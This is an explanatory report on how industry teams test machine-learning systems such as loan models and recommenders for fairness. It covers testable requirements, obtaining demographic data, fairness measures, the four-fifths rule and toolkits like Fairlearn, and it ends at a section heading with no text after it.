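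People may also be unable to report that a product fails them. One data scientist pointed out that someone who cannot use a voice product because of a speech disability cannot use it to give feedback either. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a product works for disabled people.

All these accounts come from one company, and usually from one member of each team, so they cannot show how common the omission is elsewhere. However, people in several different jobs described it.

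### Writing a requirement that a team can test

After choosing a harm and the groups to compare, a team has to write the choice down precisely enough for a tester to apply it. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) attributes many vague requirements to knowledge about fairness being scattered across law, ethics and engineering. A precise requirement may still not be a fairness requirement. One of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees translated a concern into the rule that a model must predict traffic consistently "across all road types", which a team could test but which compares roads rather than people.

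The vague loan requirement mentioned earlier, that "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background", comes from the position paper *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025). "Treated fairly" could refer to approval rates, wrong decisions or something else, and "financial background" could include income, employment history or place of residence. Taken literally, the requirement would even forbid a bank from considering whether an applicant can afford the loan.

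The bank therefore has to decide which differences in treatment are legitimate. The position paper gives a clear case from another field: an authority may refuse to let blind people take a driving test. Suppose the bank decides that income and credit score may affect a loan decision but that living in a poor area may not. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes the usual order of the remaining work, in which experts select the attributes, then a measure, and finally a threshold for how much unfairness is acceptable. Following that order, and adding a data source, the bank might write:

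> Among applicants in the same band of income and credit score, the approval rate for those in the poorest fifth of postal districts must be no more than five percentage points below the rate for those living elsewhere. Each quarter, testers will check this using all applications decided in the previous 12 months, with postal codes matched to official income statistics. If either group has fewer than 2,000 applicants in a band, they will report that band as untested.

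A tester can apply this requirement without asking what its author meant. Suppose that, in one band, the bank approved 2,400 of 4,000 applicants from other districts (60%) but only 1,060 of 2,000 from the poorest districts (53%). The gap is seven points, so the system fails. Each part of the requirement settles one question and leaves others open.

| Choice | What it settles | What it leaves out |
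|---|---|---|
| Groups: the poorest fifth of postal districts and all others | Whom to compare, using addresses the bank already has | Poor people in richer districts; differences by race, gender, age or disability |
| Measure: approval rates within the same band of income and credit score | That income and credit score may affect the decision | Whether the credit score is itself unfair; interest rates; how the bank words a refusal |
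| Tolerance: five percentage points | When the test fails | Why five points is acceptable; a gap of four points that lasts for years |
| Data source: 12 months of decided applications | Which cases count, so that another tester gets the same answer | People who never applied; a new model that has made no decisions yet |

The measure in this example is a form of conditional statistical parity, which *I think this is fair* (2025) defines as an equal chance of a favourable result once legitimate features have been taken into account. The bank could instead have compared approval rates only among creditworthy applicants, but it does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It chose postal districts because it has everyone's address but may have no record of their race.

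The tolerance is the easiest part to manipulate. No calculation can establish that a five-point gap is fair and a six-point gap is not, so someone has to defend the number. If the lending department sets it alone, it may pick a figure that the current model already meets. Colleagues have reason to be suspicious if the department saw the first results and then set the tolerance just above the gap those results showed.

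## Getting test data on each group

Many teams know which groups they want to compare but cannot tell which people in their data belong to them. A bank, for example, may have its applicants' addresses but no record of their race.

### Why the records are missing

Holstein and colleagues reported in 2019 that most methods for detecting unfairness required each individual's sensitive attributes, but many interviewees' teams could get such information only for a whole region or organisation, if at all. For example, a federal privacy law and local school policies usually prevent companies that make software for American schools from collecting pupils' demographics. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographics would be at least "very" useful.

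A few teams had tried to work with the coarser figures but soon gave up for lack of time and staff. The figures could also be misleading, because a team might know the make-up of a school but not that only its gifted pupils used the product.

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, mostly technology companies. About 80% of the interviewees worked in the United States. Almost every company that collected its own data had customers' gender and age and often used them to look for bias. Few had data on race, except in employment, healthcare and some financial services, so most did not test for racial bias. A product manager in social media said people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

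The interviewees gave several reasons:

- Privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives race special protection that it does not give to gender or age. It does not forbid companies to collect race in order to detect bias, but many legal teams preferred to avoid the risk, even in the United States.
- Fear of lawsuits. A company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to correct it may have produced evidence against itself.
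- Public distrust. Managers expected customers to ask why a technology company wanted to know their race.
- Clients' control of the data. Companies that sell software to other businesses often never see the records of the people it affects, and neither do many outside auditors.

One of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees, who worked with data from organisations such as banks, could see only about 40% of it.

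When data collection is restricted, teams tend to test for whatever they can measure. One manager in Andrus and colleagues' study said that the team prioritized gender because it was not allowed to collect anything else. If every product's fairness report covers only gender and age, teams probably chose which groups to compare based on the data available.

### What has changed since

Some large American companies now routinely estimate race. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in preventing discrimination in lending, including engineers, lawyers and current or former regulators. Lenders commonly infer race from surname and address, a method that regulators have accepted. Lenders were already doing this in 2020, when it was rare in other industries. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under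 Privacy Constraints* that LinkedIn now uses the same method to test its ranking systems, and they cite related systems at Airbnb and Meta.

This progress is mostly limited to race. Lenders still have little data on disability or national origin, and one engineer said firms were "not very interested" in testing for other characteristics because regulators had not objected. Black and colleagues found that having an accepted way to estimate race gives lenders a reason not to ask people directly.

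Many lenders don't let the people who build their models see even estimated demographic data, for fear that someone will put race into a model. One engineer said that when a model failed a fairness test, its builders had to change it without seeing the analysis. Another lender gave its builders a tool that reported disparities without revealing anyone's race. The lender limited how often they could run it, because they could have worked out demographic information from many repeated tests.

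After the interviews, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed "disparate impact" from its main rule on credit discrimination. The term refers to practices that disadvantage a group, intentionally or not, without a sufficient business reason. Courts have consistently held that the underlying statute still forbids such practices, but lenders now have less reason to expect an inspector to ask for the test.

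The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, permits some tests that companies had been afraid to run. Providers of high-risk systems may use specially protected data to detect bias if they meet six conditions. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), they must record why anonymised or synthetic data would not have been enough, log everyone who looks at the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a November 2025 proposal to extend this permission to the providers and users of all AI systems.

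### Asking people for the attribute

The most direct solution is to ask customers which groups they belong to. A team can then see how its system treated real customers, grouped as they describe themselves. A healthcare organisation in Andrus and colleagues' study had recorded its patients' languages, and its model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for those who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of information about sepsis in Spanish, which they could not have found without the language records.

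But only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race in its voluntary survey, and they differ systematically from the rest. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, but the corrected results reliably showed only which group did worse, not by how much.

People may also withhold an attribute because they expect discrimination. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of people who hide their gender when applying for jobs in a field dominated by the other gender. A test that drops incomplete records would then leave out some of the applicants who most need to be included. A team can partly check for this problem by comparing the system's results for people who answered with its results for everyone else. If the results differ widely, the people who answered don't represent the others well.

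Answers to demographic questions can be ambiguous. On one social network, "unknown" gender covered both people who had skipped the question and people who had declined to say. Even complete answers describe only the people who use the system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that comparing current applicants can miss the exclusion of people who never applied.

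### Recruiting people

A team can instead invite people from each group to try the product, with their consent and usually for pay. Some companies that would not collect data on their customers' race did collect it in these studies, after a strict legal review. The studies often provide the best evidence available for products that respond to faces, voices or gestures, because the team can watch the system fail and see what the person was doing at the time.

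Test participants have to resemble the people who will use the product. One of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees worked with a dataset from the United States that did not match Black people in Ecuador, and the model kept failing to recognise people with dark skin. The team might have missed the problem if it had tested only on other images from the same dataset. Testing on colleagues would not have helped much either, since the interviewee said that few people at the company had dark skin. The company now has its own staff to create and label data.

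Most sets of recruited participants are also small. A researcher who worked on chatbots told Holstein and colleagues that the team could get only eight or ten participants at a time. The team tried to make each set diverse, but ten people spread over several demographic groups means one or two from each.

Suppose a bank approves 90% of qualified applicants from a large group, where "qualified" means that they meet its written lending criteria. In a smaller group it approves 80%. Whether this shows a real difference depends on how many people the 80% describes. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range of true approval rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. For an observed rate p among n people, its limits are

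(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

| Approved in the smaller group | 95% Wilson interval | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | Very little: the true rate could be higher than 90% or as low as about half |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | The rate is probably below 90%, but the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% | The gap is probably between 8 and 13 points |

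If the bank tolerates a gap of five points, only the largest sample is enough to show that the system fails. With 100 people, the bank has good evidence of a difference, but not of one larger than five points. With ten, it should report that it has too few people to tell, then read the two refusals to see whether anything went wrong.

Even if the bank approved all ten people, the interval would run from 72% to 100%, so the group could still be at a serious disadvantage. The calculation also assumes that the people are a random sample of their group, which volunteers and colleagues rarely are.

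Dividing people into finer groups makes the shortage of test data worse. Andrus and colleagues note that five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 combinations, so a team that wanted 100 people in each would need 102,400. Teams can merge groups to get larger samples, as LinkedIn did in one test by combining Black, Hispanic and Native American members. But a merged result can hide a failure that affects only one of the groups.

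### Inferring the attribute from a proxy

A proxy is information a team already has that is correlated with the attribute it lacks. American lenders and LinkedIn use surname and place of residence as proxies for race. Their method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and of people in a given area. It produces probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a person is white and a 30% chance that they are Black.

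LinkedIn counts each member partly towards every racial group, in proportion to the estimated probability that they belong to it. The rate for a group is the average of all members' results, weighted by these probabilities. One team holds the probabilities and another holds the results. They exchange the data in encrypted form and decrypt only the totals, so neither team can see a member's estimated race alongside that member's result.

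Estimating race from names and addresses lets a company test for racial differences among millions of people who never stated their race. But uncertain guesses make real gaps look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. Based on name and address, half of all applicants have a 70% chance of being white, and the other half have a 70% chance of being Black. Assume these probabilities are accurate and that, within each race, approval does not depend on name or address. The bank will then approve 74% of the mostly white half and 66% of the mostly Black half. Weighting these results by the probabilities gives estimated approval rates of 71.6% for white applicants and 68.4% for Black applicants. The estimated gap is about three points instead of the real 20, so the system would pass a test that allowed a gap of five.

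Osoba and colleagues, who all worked at LinkedIn, tested two ranking systems and found no statistically significant disparity in either. They acknowledge that uncertain estimates shrink measured gaps, which makes the result weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The method also depends on American census data, and LinkedIn leaves out residents of some states because of local privacy laws.

Home-made proxies are riskier. A hiring company in Holstein and colleagues' study built a tool to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was "buggy". Other teams use a proxy only to decide whether to investigate further, for example by treating customers' subscription level as a rough sign of wealth. That is sensible if they follow up on a large gap between groups, but a small gap doesn't show that the system is fair, because the measure is so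 rough.

Some practitioners would not infer race or sexual orientation without people's informed consent. However, if users of a platform treat each other differently based on the race they perceive, the team needs to know how people are perceived, and a guess may measure that better than a person's actual race.

### Altering existing inputs

A team can also change the inputs it already has, which requires no information about customers. One interviewee in de Souza Santos and colleagues' study described editing images to change people's shirts, positions and hand features, which fits the company's project on translating sign language. Another varied the lighting and added visual noise.

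A tester could turn such edits into a paired-input test by running the same clip with and without the signer's hands darkened and comparing the translations. If the translation changes, the edit caused it, since nothing else is different. The test takes little effort, and testers can repeat it on every clip. Testers of chatbots do something similar with pairs of prompts.

The translation may have changed because the edited image looks unlike anything a camera would produce, rather than because of skin colour. De Souza Santos and colleagues warn that changing sensitive attributes can create unrealistic tests and false alarms. A tester can check by making an equally heavy edit unrelated to any group, such as recolouring the wall behind the signer. If that also spoils the translation, the system is probably sensitive to editing in general.

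A system can also pass a test on edited clips too easily. Darkening the hands in a well-lit clip doesn't reproduce what a cheap camera records when someone with dark skin signs in a dim room. Editing also adds no new signers, so a thousand altered clips of five people still show only how those five sign.

### Generating synthetic examples

When a group is missing from the data altogether, some teams create artificial members of it. Interviewees in the same company used generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces artificial examples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two are trained against each other until the artificial examples become hard to detect. One data team member wanted to create people with characteristics "that were not on the original dataset".

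Such examples let a team try out rare cases before finding anyone to recruit. If the system fails on an artificial signer with a missing finger, the team has a good reason to look for a real one. But the team cannot use the results to estimate how often the system will fail in practice, because nobody knows how closely the artificial people resemble the real group.

Generated data are least reliable for the groups where teams need them most. A generative network learns from examples, so if the data contain almost no one from a group, it has to extrapolate from everyone else. The dark-skinned signers it generates may be little more than recoloured versions of the light-skinned ones. One of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees said that AI-generated images had become "a big concern" and that the team hadn't known this at the beginning. Testing with even a few real people can expose the problem.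 If the system does well on hundreds of artificial members of a group but fails on several of the first real ones, the team should stop relying on the artificial results.

### Balancing the training data is not testing the system

Interviewees often described the last two methods as fairness testing when they were using them to improve the training data. The interviewee who varied lighting and noise did it "to extend the training set". Of Boufaied and colleagues' 26 interviewees, 14 said they handled fairness requirements by working on data and models, such as by cleaning records and balancing groups. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem said they had collected more training data.

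Balancing the data doesn't always make a system fairer, so the team still has to test the result. Suppose the bank adds records of older applicants to its training data until they make up half of it. If those records have label bias, the model learns from more wrong refusals.

A team may copy or invent training records if that helps the model learn, but for testing it needs records that were not used in training, from real people where possible, with enough people in each group to support a conclusion. If the team generates artificial faces and uses half for training and half for testing, the model may pass because it has learned the generator's peculiarities. Ten copies of 50 people's records make 500 rows but still represent only 50 people, and if copies end up in both sets, the model will be tested on records it was trained on.

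Good test data can show a team what to correct in its training data. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant whose model "only recognized actions performed by white people". Another participant called a more varied test set "key" to finding bias. This study is based on the same four projects and the same weeks of interviews as the one on fairness testing. Holstein and colleagues interviewed someone working on image-captioning software whose team designed its test set around the failures it suspected. The team found that the software often labelled female doctors as nurses, and traced the error to an imbalance in the training images.

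## Measuring differences between groups and acting on them

Once a team knows which group each person in its test data belongs to, it can calculate how differently the system treats the groups. Only three of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed used explicit fairness measures. Another 11 used general performance measures as a stand-in, and 12 did little or no evaluation. One of the paper's tables gives different counts for these three categories: two, 16 and eight. One practitioner who used a fairness measure called it "equal opportunity of all demographic parity", which combines the names of two different measures.

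Data scientists and programmers at the company that de Souza Santos and colleagues studied used accuracy, precision and recall. In the loan example, accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Precision is the share of approved applicants who are qualified, and recall is the share of qualified applicants whom the model approves. One participant used all three "to ensure that there are no apparent biases". Another warned that accuracy can hide a model's real performance when the data are unbalanced, and a third said the team had wrongly believed its model was performing well because it used unsuitable measures.

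### Three measures of group fairness

Suppose the bank's loan officers check 1,000 past applications against its written lending criteria and mark each applicant as qualified or unqualified. The bank then runs the applications through its model.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400, of whom the model approves 360 | 100, of whom the model approves 72 |
| Unqualified applicants | 400, of whom the model approves 80 | 100, of whom the model approves 2 |

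Three common conditions compare different parts of this table. In the formulas, P(approved | A) is the probability that the model approves an applicant from group A.

- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).
- Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among qualified applicants: P(approved | qualified, A) = P(approved | qualified, B).
- Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also equal approval rates among unqualified applicants: P(approved | unqualified, A) = P(approved | unqualified, B).

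Demographic parity is also called statistical parity. Boufaied and colleagues give both terms the same definition in their introduction, but in one passage they treat them as different measures that are hard to satisfy together.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 680 of 800 (85%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Approval rate | 440 of 800 (55%) | 74 of 200 (37%) |
| Approval rate among qualified applicants (recall) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
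| Approval rate among unqualified applicants | 80 of 400 (20%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Precision | 360 of 440 (82%) | 72 of 74 (97%) |

The model breaks all three conditions but is equally accurate for both groups. Many interviewees did not calculate accuracy separately for each group, and a team that did would still find nothing wrong.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it counts all mistakes equally. The model misjudges 15% of applicants in each group, but 80 of the 120 mistakes in group A are loans to unqualified people, while 28 of the 30 in group B are refusals of qualified people. A qualified applicant therefore has a 10% chance of refusal in group A and a 28% chance in group B.

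Precision is even more misleading, since it makes the model look better for group B. The model approves so few doubtful applicants in that group that almost everyone it approves is qualified. Recall, the rate that equal opportunity compares, reveals the gap, but only if the team calculates it by group. Recall across all 1,000 applicants is 86%, which would not raise concern.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on someone's judgement of who is qualified. Suppose the loan officers wrongly marked 20 qualified people in group B as unqualified, and the model refused them all. The model has approved only 72 of 120 qualified applicants, or 60%, but the 20 refusals count as correct. Demographic parity does not have this weakness because it ignores qualifications, but this also means a bank can satisfy it by approving unqualified applicants.

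### The four-fifths rule

Group B's approval rate divided by group A's is 37 ÷ 55, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule long used by American employment regulators, agencies generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact if an employer selects people from one group at less than 0.8 times the highest rate for any group. An employer whose hiring rates matched the bank's approval rates would fall below that threshold.

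Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 80% threshold to guidance that California issued in 1972. According to an account they cite, the drafters wanted a statistical test, but the staff who would enforce the guidance could not carry one out. Some drafters favoured 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in guidelines issued in 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to choose among them. The agencies stated that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

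The four-fifths rule, a screening device in American employment law, compares the rates at which two groups are selected. Computer scientists named the ratio of these rates "disparate impact" and treated 0.8 as the line between fair and unfair. Six of the seven software packages that Watkins and Chen examined in February 2022 suggested that threshold. In American law, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. A court also considers whom to compare, whether chance could explain the difference, whether a particular practice caused it, and whether the business needs that practice. The main fair-lending regulations do not mention the rule, so a bank that uses it is borrowing it from employment law.

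The ratio is a poor general pass mark even apart from the law:

- It ignores the number of people. If a company hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84 and the company passes, although chance could hardly produce so large a difference. A company that hires five of ten men and three of ten women fails, although chance easily could.
- It depends on which outcome the tester counts. Approval rates of 95% and 85% give a ratio of 0.89, but the corresponding refusal rates are 5% and 15%, so one group's members are three times as likely to be refused.
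- It is easy to satisfy without helping the people the model has wronged. The bank could raise the ratio to 0.8 by approving 14 more unqualified applicants from group B. It would still refuse 28% of the qualified ones.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines. A team can still use the ratio as regulators did, as a reason to investigate, but it would need to justify a threshold of 0.8 for its own product before using it to pass a system.

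### Why measures can conflict

Suppose another model approves 90% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. If half of group A is qualified and a quarter of group B is, the model approves 55% of group A and 37.5% of group B. These approval rates are almost the same as the first model's, although this model has the same error rates in both groups.

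In general, if a model satisfies equalized odds, the difference between its approval rates is

(q_A − q_B) × (r − f),

where q is the share of each group that is qualified, r is the approval rate among qualified applicants and f is the rate among unqualified ones. The difference disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or the model approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. Otherwise the bank has to give up either demographic parity or equalized odds.

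Other pairs of measures conflict in a similar way. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If its predictions of reoffending are equally reliable for Black and white defendants, its error rates cannot also be equal. A team therefore has to decide which measure matters most before it sees the results, because otherwise it could report only the one that its system passes.

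### How recommender engineers choose measures

A recommender system chooses which products, videos or posts to show each user and in what order, whereas a loan model gives a yes or no answer. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 practitioners who built recommender systems at seven big technology companies. The interviews took place in 2022 and lasted 45 minutes to an hour.

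The engineers first guessed, based on earlier projects, what might be unfair in the training data, then adapted an old measure or wrote a new one to check. One engineer called these first measures "intuition-based". Before release, they looked through the results by hand for anything unexpected. After release, they used data from real users to search for problems they had missed. They typically wrote more than five new fairness measures per project.

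Interviewees had several reasons for not taking measures from research papers. One engineer had no time to read the literature properly. Another said that even with relevant research, the team would have to work out a formula and program it themselves, because each product is so different. About half the interviewees also had trouble reusing their own company's old measures, because they could find the code but no record of why a colleague had written it that way.

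A measure written for one product can capture a harm that a standard formula would miss. A video service, for instance, may want to know whether new creators ever get a chance to reach viewers. But engineers who rely on intuition mostly find problems they already suspect. Yan and colleagues also point out that a company may end up judging its products by different standards. Teams that invent measures as they go can also drop the ones that give unwelcome results. This may be happening if the list changes after every bad result and nobody has recorded why.

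Some difficulties are specific to recommender systems, which serve both the people who see the recommendations and the people who want to be recommended. A change that gives small sellers more exposure may give buyers less relevant results. Even when aims are compatible, engineers have to divide their time between them. One participant had to check demographic parity for job seekers in one region while making sure that advertisers in several regions followed different rules.

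There may also be thousands of groups to compare. One engineer said it was "nearly impossible to ensure uniformity across all", and another had too little data on most of them. Testing every group would also produce false positives. If a team runs 1,000 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and the system treats every group alike, about 50 will appear to show a difference by chance.

Past data are also of limited use for testing a recommender before release. They record how people responded to the old system's choices, but the new system will show people different things. Its choices also affect the data it later learns from. A video that gets a few early views may be recommended more often and move further ahead of equally good videos. A single comparison at launch would miss a gap that grows this way.

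All 11 interviewees had technical jobs at companies with more than a billion customers a year. Their accounts are weak evidence about smaller companies, which may have no earlier measures to adapt and too few users for problems to show up after release.

### What A/B tests and explanation tools can detect

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a system and compares the results. A participant in de Souza Santos and colleagues' study used these tests to check whether a model was biased for or against a particular group of users. One of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees relied on them to judge whether a chatbot was fair.

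A/B tests can show whether a change to the system helps or harms a group, but not whether either version is fair. If both versions of the loan model reject 28% of qualified applicants from group B, an A/B test will find no difference between them. To detect unfairness within one version, the bank has to compare groups of applicants or run a paired-input test.

A team also has to separate the results of an A/B test by group. Suppose a new application form raises the completion rate by three percentage points in group A, which makes up 80% of users, and lowers it by two points in group B. The overall rate rises by two points, so the team may release the form as an improvement. Because group B is small, the test may have to run much longer to detect the decline.

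Explanation tools estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one case, records the model's answers, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's behaviour near that case. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, and uses a method from game theory to divide that difference among the inputs. If the average score is 60 and an applicant scores 40, SHAP might attribute 12 points of the difference to savings, six to postal code and two to income.

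If the tool shows that postal code often counts heavily against applicants from group B, testers can investigate whether it is a proxy for race. But the tool cannot show whether the bank has a good reason to use postal codes, or whether approval rates differ between groups. It may also split the influence of race among several correlated inputs, such as postal code, employer and type of account, so that each one looks unimportant.

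Only one of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees, an early-career computer vision engineer, reported using LIME and SHAP, and she described the benefit as better accuracy. Image models are harder to examine with these tools because a single pixel means little by itself. Another interviewee complained that a "neural network uses everything in the image".

### Finding the cause of a gap

When a customer complains, a team first has to find out whether the complaint is an isolated case or part of a pattern. A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that it would be much easier to persuade coworkers to fix a problem if someone could produce a hundred examples. A bank, for example, could search for refused applications similar to the complainant's, then check how often it refused equally qualified people from other groups.

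The team then has to find which part of the system causes the gap. Many of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees struggled with this, especially when they regarded the model as a black box, and some teams had wasted considerable time on dead ends. In the survey, 63% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem wanted help deciding whether to work on the training data or the model.

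Reading the failed cases is an easy first step. Suppose many of the 28 qualified group B applicants whom the bank's model refused have several part-time jobs. The application form may have room for only one employer, so the model doesn't receive the rest of their income. More training data would not help, because the new records would omit the same information. The bank can test this explanation by entering the full income by hand and running those applications again. If the model now approves them, the income missing from the form caused the refusals.

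If the form is not the cause, the bank can look for label bias by asking several loan officers to review the same applications without names or addresses. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring described a similar idea to Holstein and colleagues. The engineer's team trained its model on marks from human scorers, and wanted to mix in artificial essays for them to mark that expressed the same content in another group's style. Different marks for the same content would suggest that the model was learning the scorers' prejudice.

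### Choosing a fix and watching for side effects

Possible fixes include collecting more data, switching to another model, changing what the model optimises during training, and adjusting its outputs afterwards. Teams differ on which to try first. Holstein and colleagues interviewed practitioners from two image captioning teams. One team usually began by collecting more data, while the other treated this as a last resort because of the cost.

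Teams that did collect more data rarely knew how much they needed. One product manager called the method "hope and trial and error", and a developer on the same team said the first estimates were often wrong, which was a problem when each answer took two weeks. Teams also needed people who could recognise what was missing. The same developer's team had software that misidentified major celebrities from some countries, but the developer did not know what Taiwanese celebrities looked like and so could not choose the right pictures. Another interviewee was uneasy about singling people out for data collection because of a personal characteristic, even to serve them better.

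A team can sometimes avoid the harm by changing the product around the model. For example, the captioning team whose software labelled female doctors as nurses replaced both words with "healthcare professional". This quickly stopped the insulting mistake but made the captions less informative for everyone, and it did not remove the model's association between women and nursing. The team would have to watch for similar associations in other captions, such as those of pilots and flight attendants.

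Some teams preferred many small repairs of this kind, which Holstein and colleagues call "band-aid" fixes, because a deeper change might have unexpected effects. A small repair may be enough for an isolated fault, but it can also cause unfairness. For example, some teams blocked certain outputs or had the system refuse certain requests, which harmed some groups of users.

Improving a system's score on a fairness measure can also make the product worse in ways the measure does not capture. The captioning developer said that after such changes, users noticed when the system worked less well for their purpose. A web-search team tried to vary the image results for "CEO", which were mostly pictures of white men. In user studies, many people disliked the idea of the company "manipulating" the results, because they saw image search as a neutral picture of society. The team saw reasons to show a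 wider range of people, but it could not settle that disagreement with a better formula.

One of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees used Pareto front analysis to compare fairness with accuracy. This method discards any option that another option beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose the bank has three candidate models:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates among qualified applicants |
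|---|---|---|
| Current model | 85% | 18 points |
| First alternative | 84% | 6 points |
| Second alternative | 83% | 9 points |

The bank can discard the second alternative, since the first is both more accurate and fairer. It still has to decide whether reducing the gap by 12 points is worth losing one point of accuracy. The analysis covers only what the bank measured, so if the first alternative treats disabled applicants worse and nobody has checked, it will still look like a good choice.

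### Retesting after a repair

A fix can move a problem from one group to another, so the team has to repeat all its comparisons, including those the system passed before. This retesting was part of a strategy that de Souza Santos and colleagues call "continuous iteration and adjustment" in the company they studied. Participants repeated the cycle of testing and fixing many times, often in response to user feedback, and one team went through several rounds with its customer.

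Repeated testing lets a team catch side effects early and learn from people who use the product. But in the published descriptions of this strategy, participants mention neither a rule for when to stop nor separate data for a final check. If a team keeps using the same test set to adjust a model, the model can score better on that set without becoming fairer to new people.

This can happen because engineers study the failures. Suppose they examine the 28 qualified applicants in group B whom the model refused and notice that 18 work for the same bus company. They adjust the model to treat that employer more favourably, and it now approves 90 of the 100 qualified applicants in group B, the same rate as in group A. But if few other applicants in group B work for the bus company, the model may still refuse more than a quarter of the qualified people who apply next month.

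It can also happen by chance, even if nobody looks at individual cases. Suppose that 52 of the 100 qualified applicants are clear approvals, eight are clear refusals, and 40 are so close to the line that each has an independent 50% chance of approval whenever the model changes slightly. Each version of the model will approve 72 of the 100 on average. If the team tries 20 versions and none is any better, there is still a 56% chance that at least one will approve 78 or more. If one approves 78, the team keeps it and reports that the gap has fallen from 18 points to 12, but the gap will return to about 18 on new applicants with the same mix of cases.

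To avoid fitting the model to the test data, engineers usually split that data before the first adjustment. They use one part as often as they like and keep the other for a final check, preferably held by someone who does not build the model. If the gap between groups has almost disappeared in the first part but remains in the second, the repair has not worked. Once the team uses the second part to guide another repair, it needs new data for the next final check, because it has started fitting the model to that part too.

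This protection is hardest to provide for small groups. If the bank splits its 100 qualified applicants from group B in half, the final check will cover only 50 people. If the model approves 36 of them, or 72%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 58% to 83%, so the bank could not tell a small improvement from none. It may have to wait for more applications or recruit people for the final check.

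## Fairness toolkits and how teams use them

Fairness toolkits are software packages, mostly free, that let users calculate rates like those in the loan example with a few lines of code and offer algorithms for narrowing gaps between groups. A bank could also calculate the rates in a spreadsheet. Two of the best-known toolkits are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and now has a community of maintainers, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360).

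### What a toolkit computes and what it leaves to the user

To check its loan model with Fairlearn, the bank supplies three columns with one row per application: whether loan officers marked the applicant as qualified, whether the model approved the applicant, and which group the applicant belongs to. The bank also chooses the measures to calculate. Fairlearn returns each measure for each group and the difference between the highest and lowest results.

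For the 1,000 applications in the example, the differences for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are all 0.18. For equalized odds, Fairlearn reports the larger of two gaps. A user who reads only these summaries, and not the rates for each group, cannot tell which group is worse off or how.

The algorithms for narrowing a gap work at different stages:

- Before training, AIF360's reweighing algorithm gives some records more influence than others.
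- During training, Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient algorithm builds a series of models, changing the weights of the records each time to reduce violations of a condition the user has chosen.
- After training, both toolkits can adjust a model's decisions, for example by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, point out that treating groups differently in this way is direct discrimination.

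An algorithm can run correctly without reducing the problem. Reweighing, for example, gives each record the weight P(g) × P(y) ÷ P(g, y), where g is the applicant's group and y is whether the applicant is qualified. If the bank's training data had the same make-up as the 1,000 applications, every applicant would get a weight of 1 (for a qualified applicant in group B, 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 1), so reweighing would change neither the data nor the gap.

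The bank still has to find out which group each applicant belongs to, decide who counts as qualified, choose the measure and set the tolerance. It also has to consider the sample size, because a toolkit reports an approval rate of 80% the same way for ten people as for 1,000. Recent versions of Fairlearn can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data, but only if the user requests it.

### Early studies of people using toolkits

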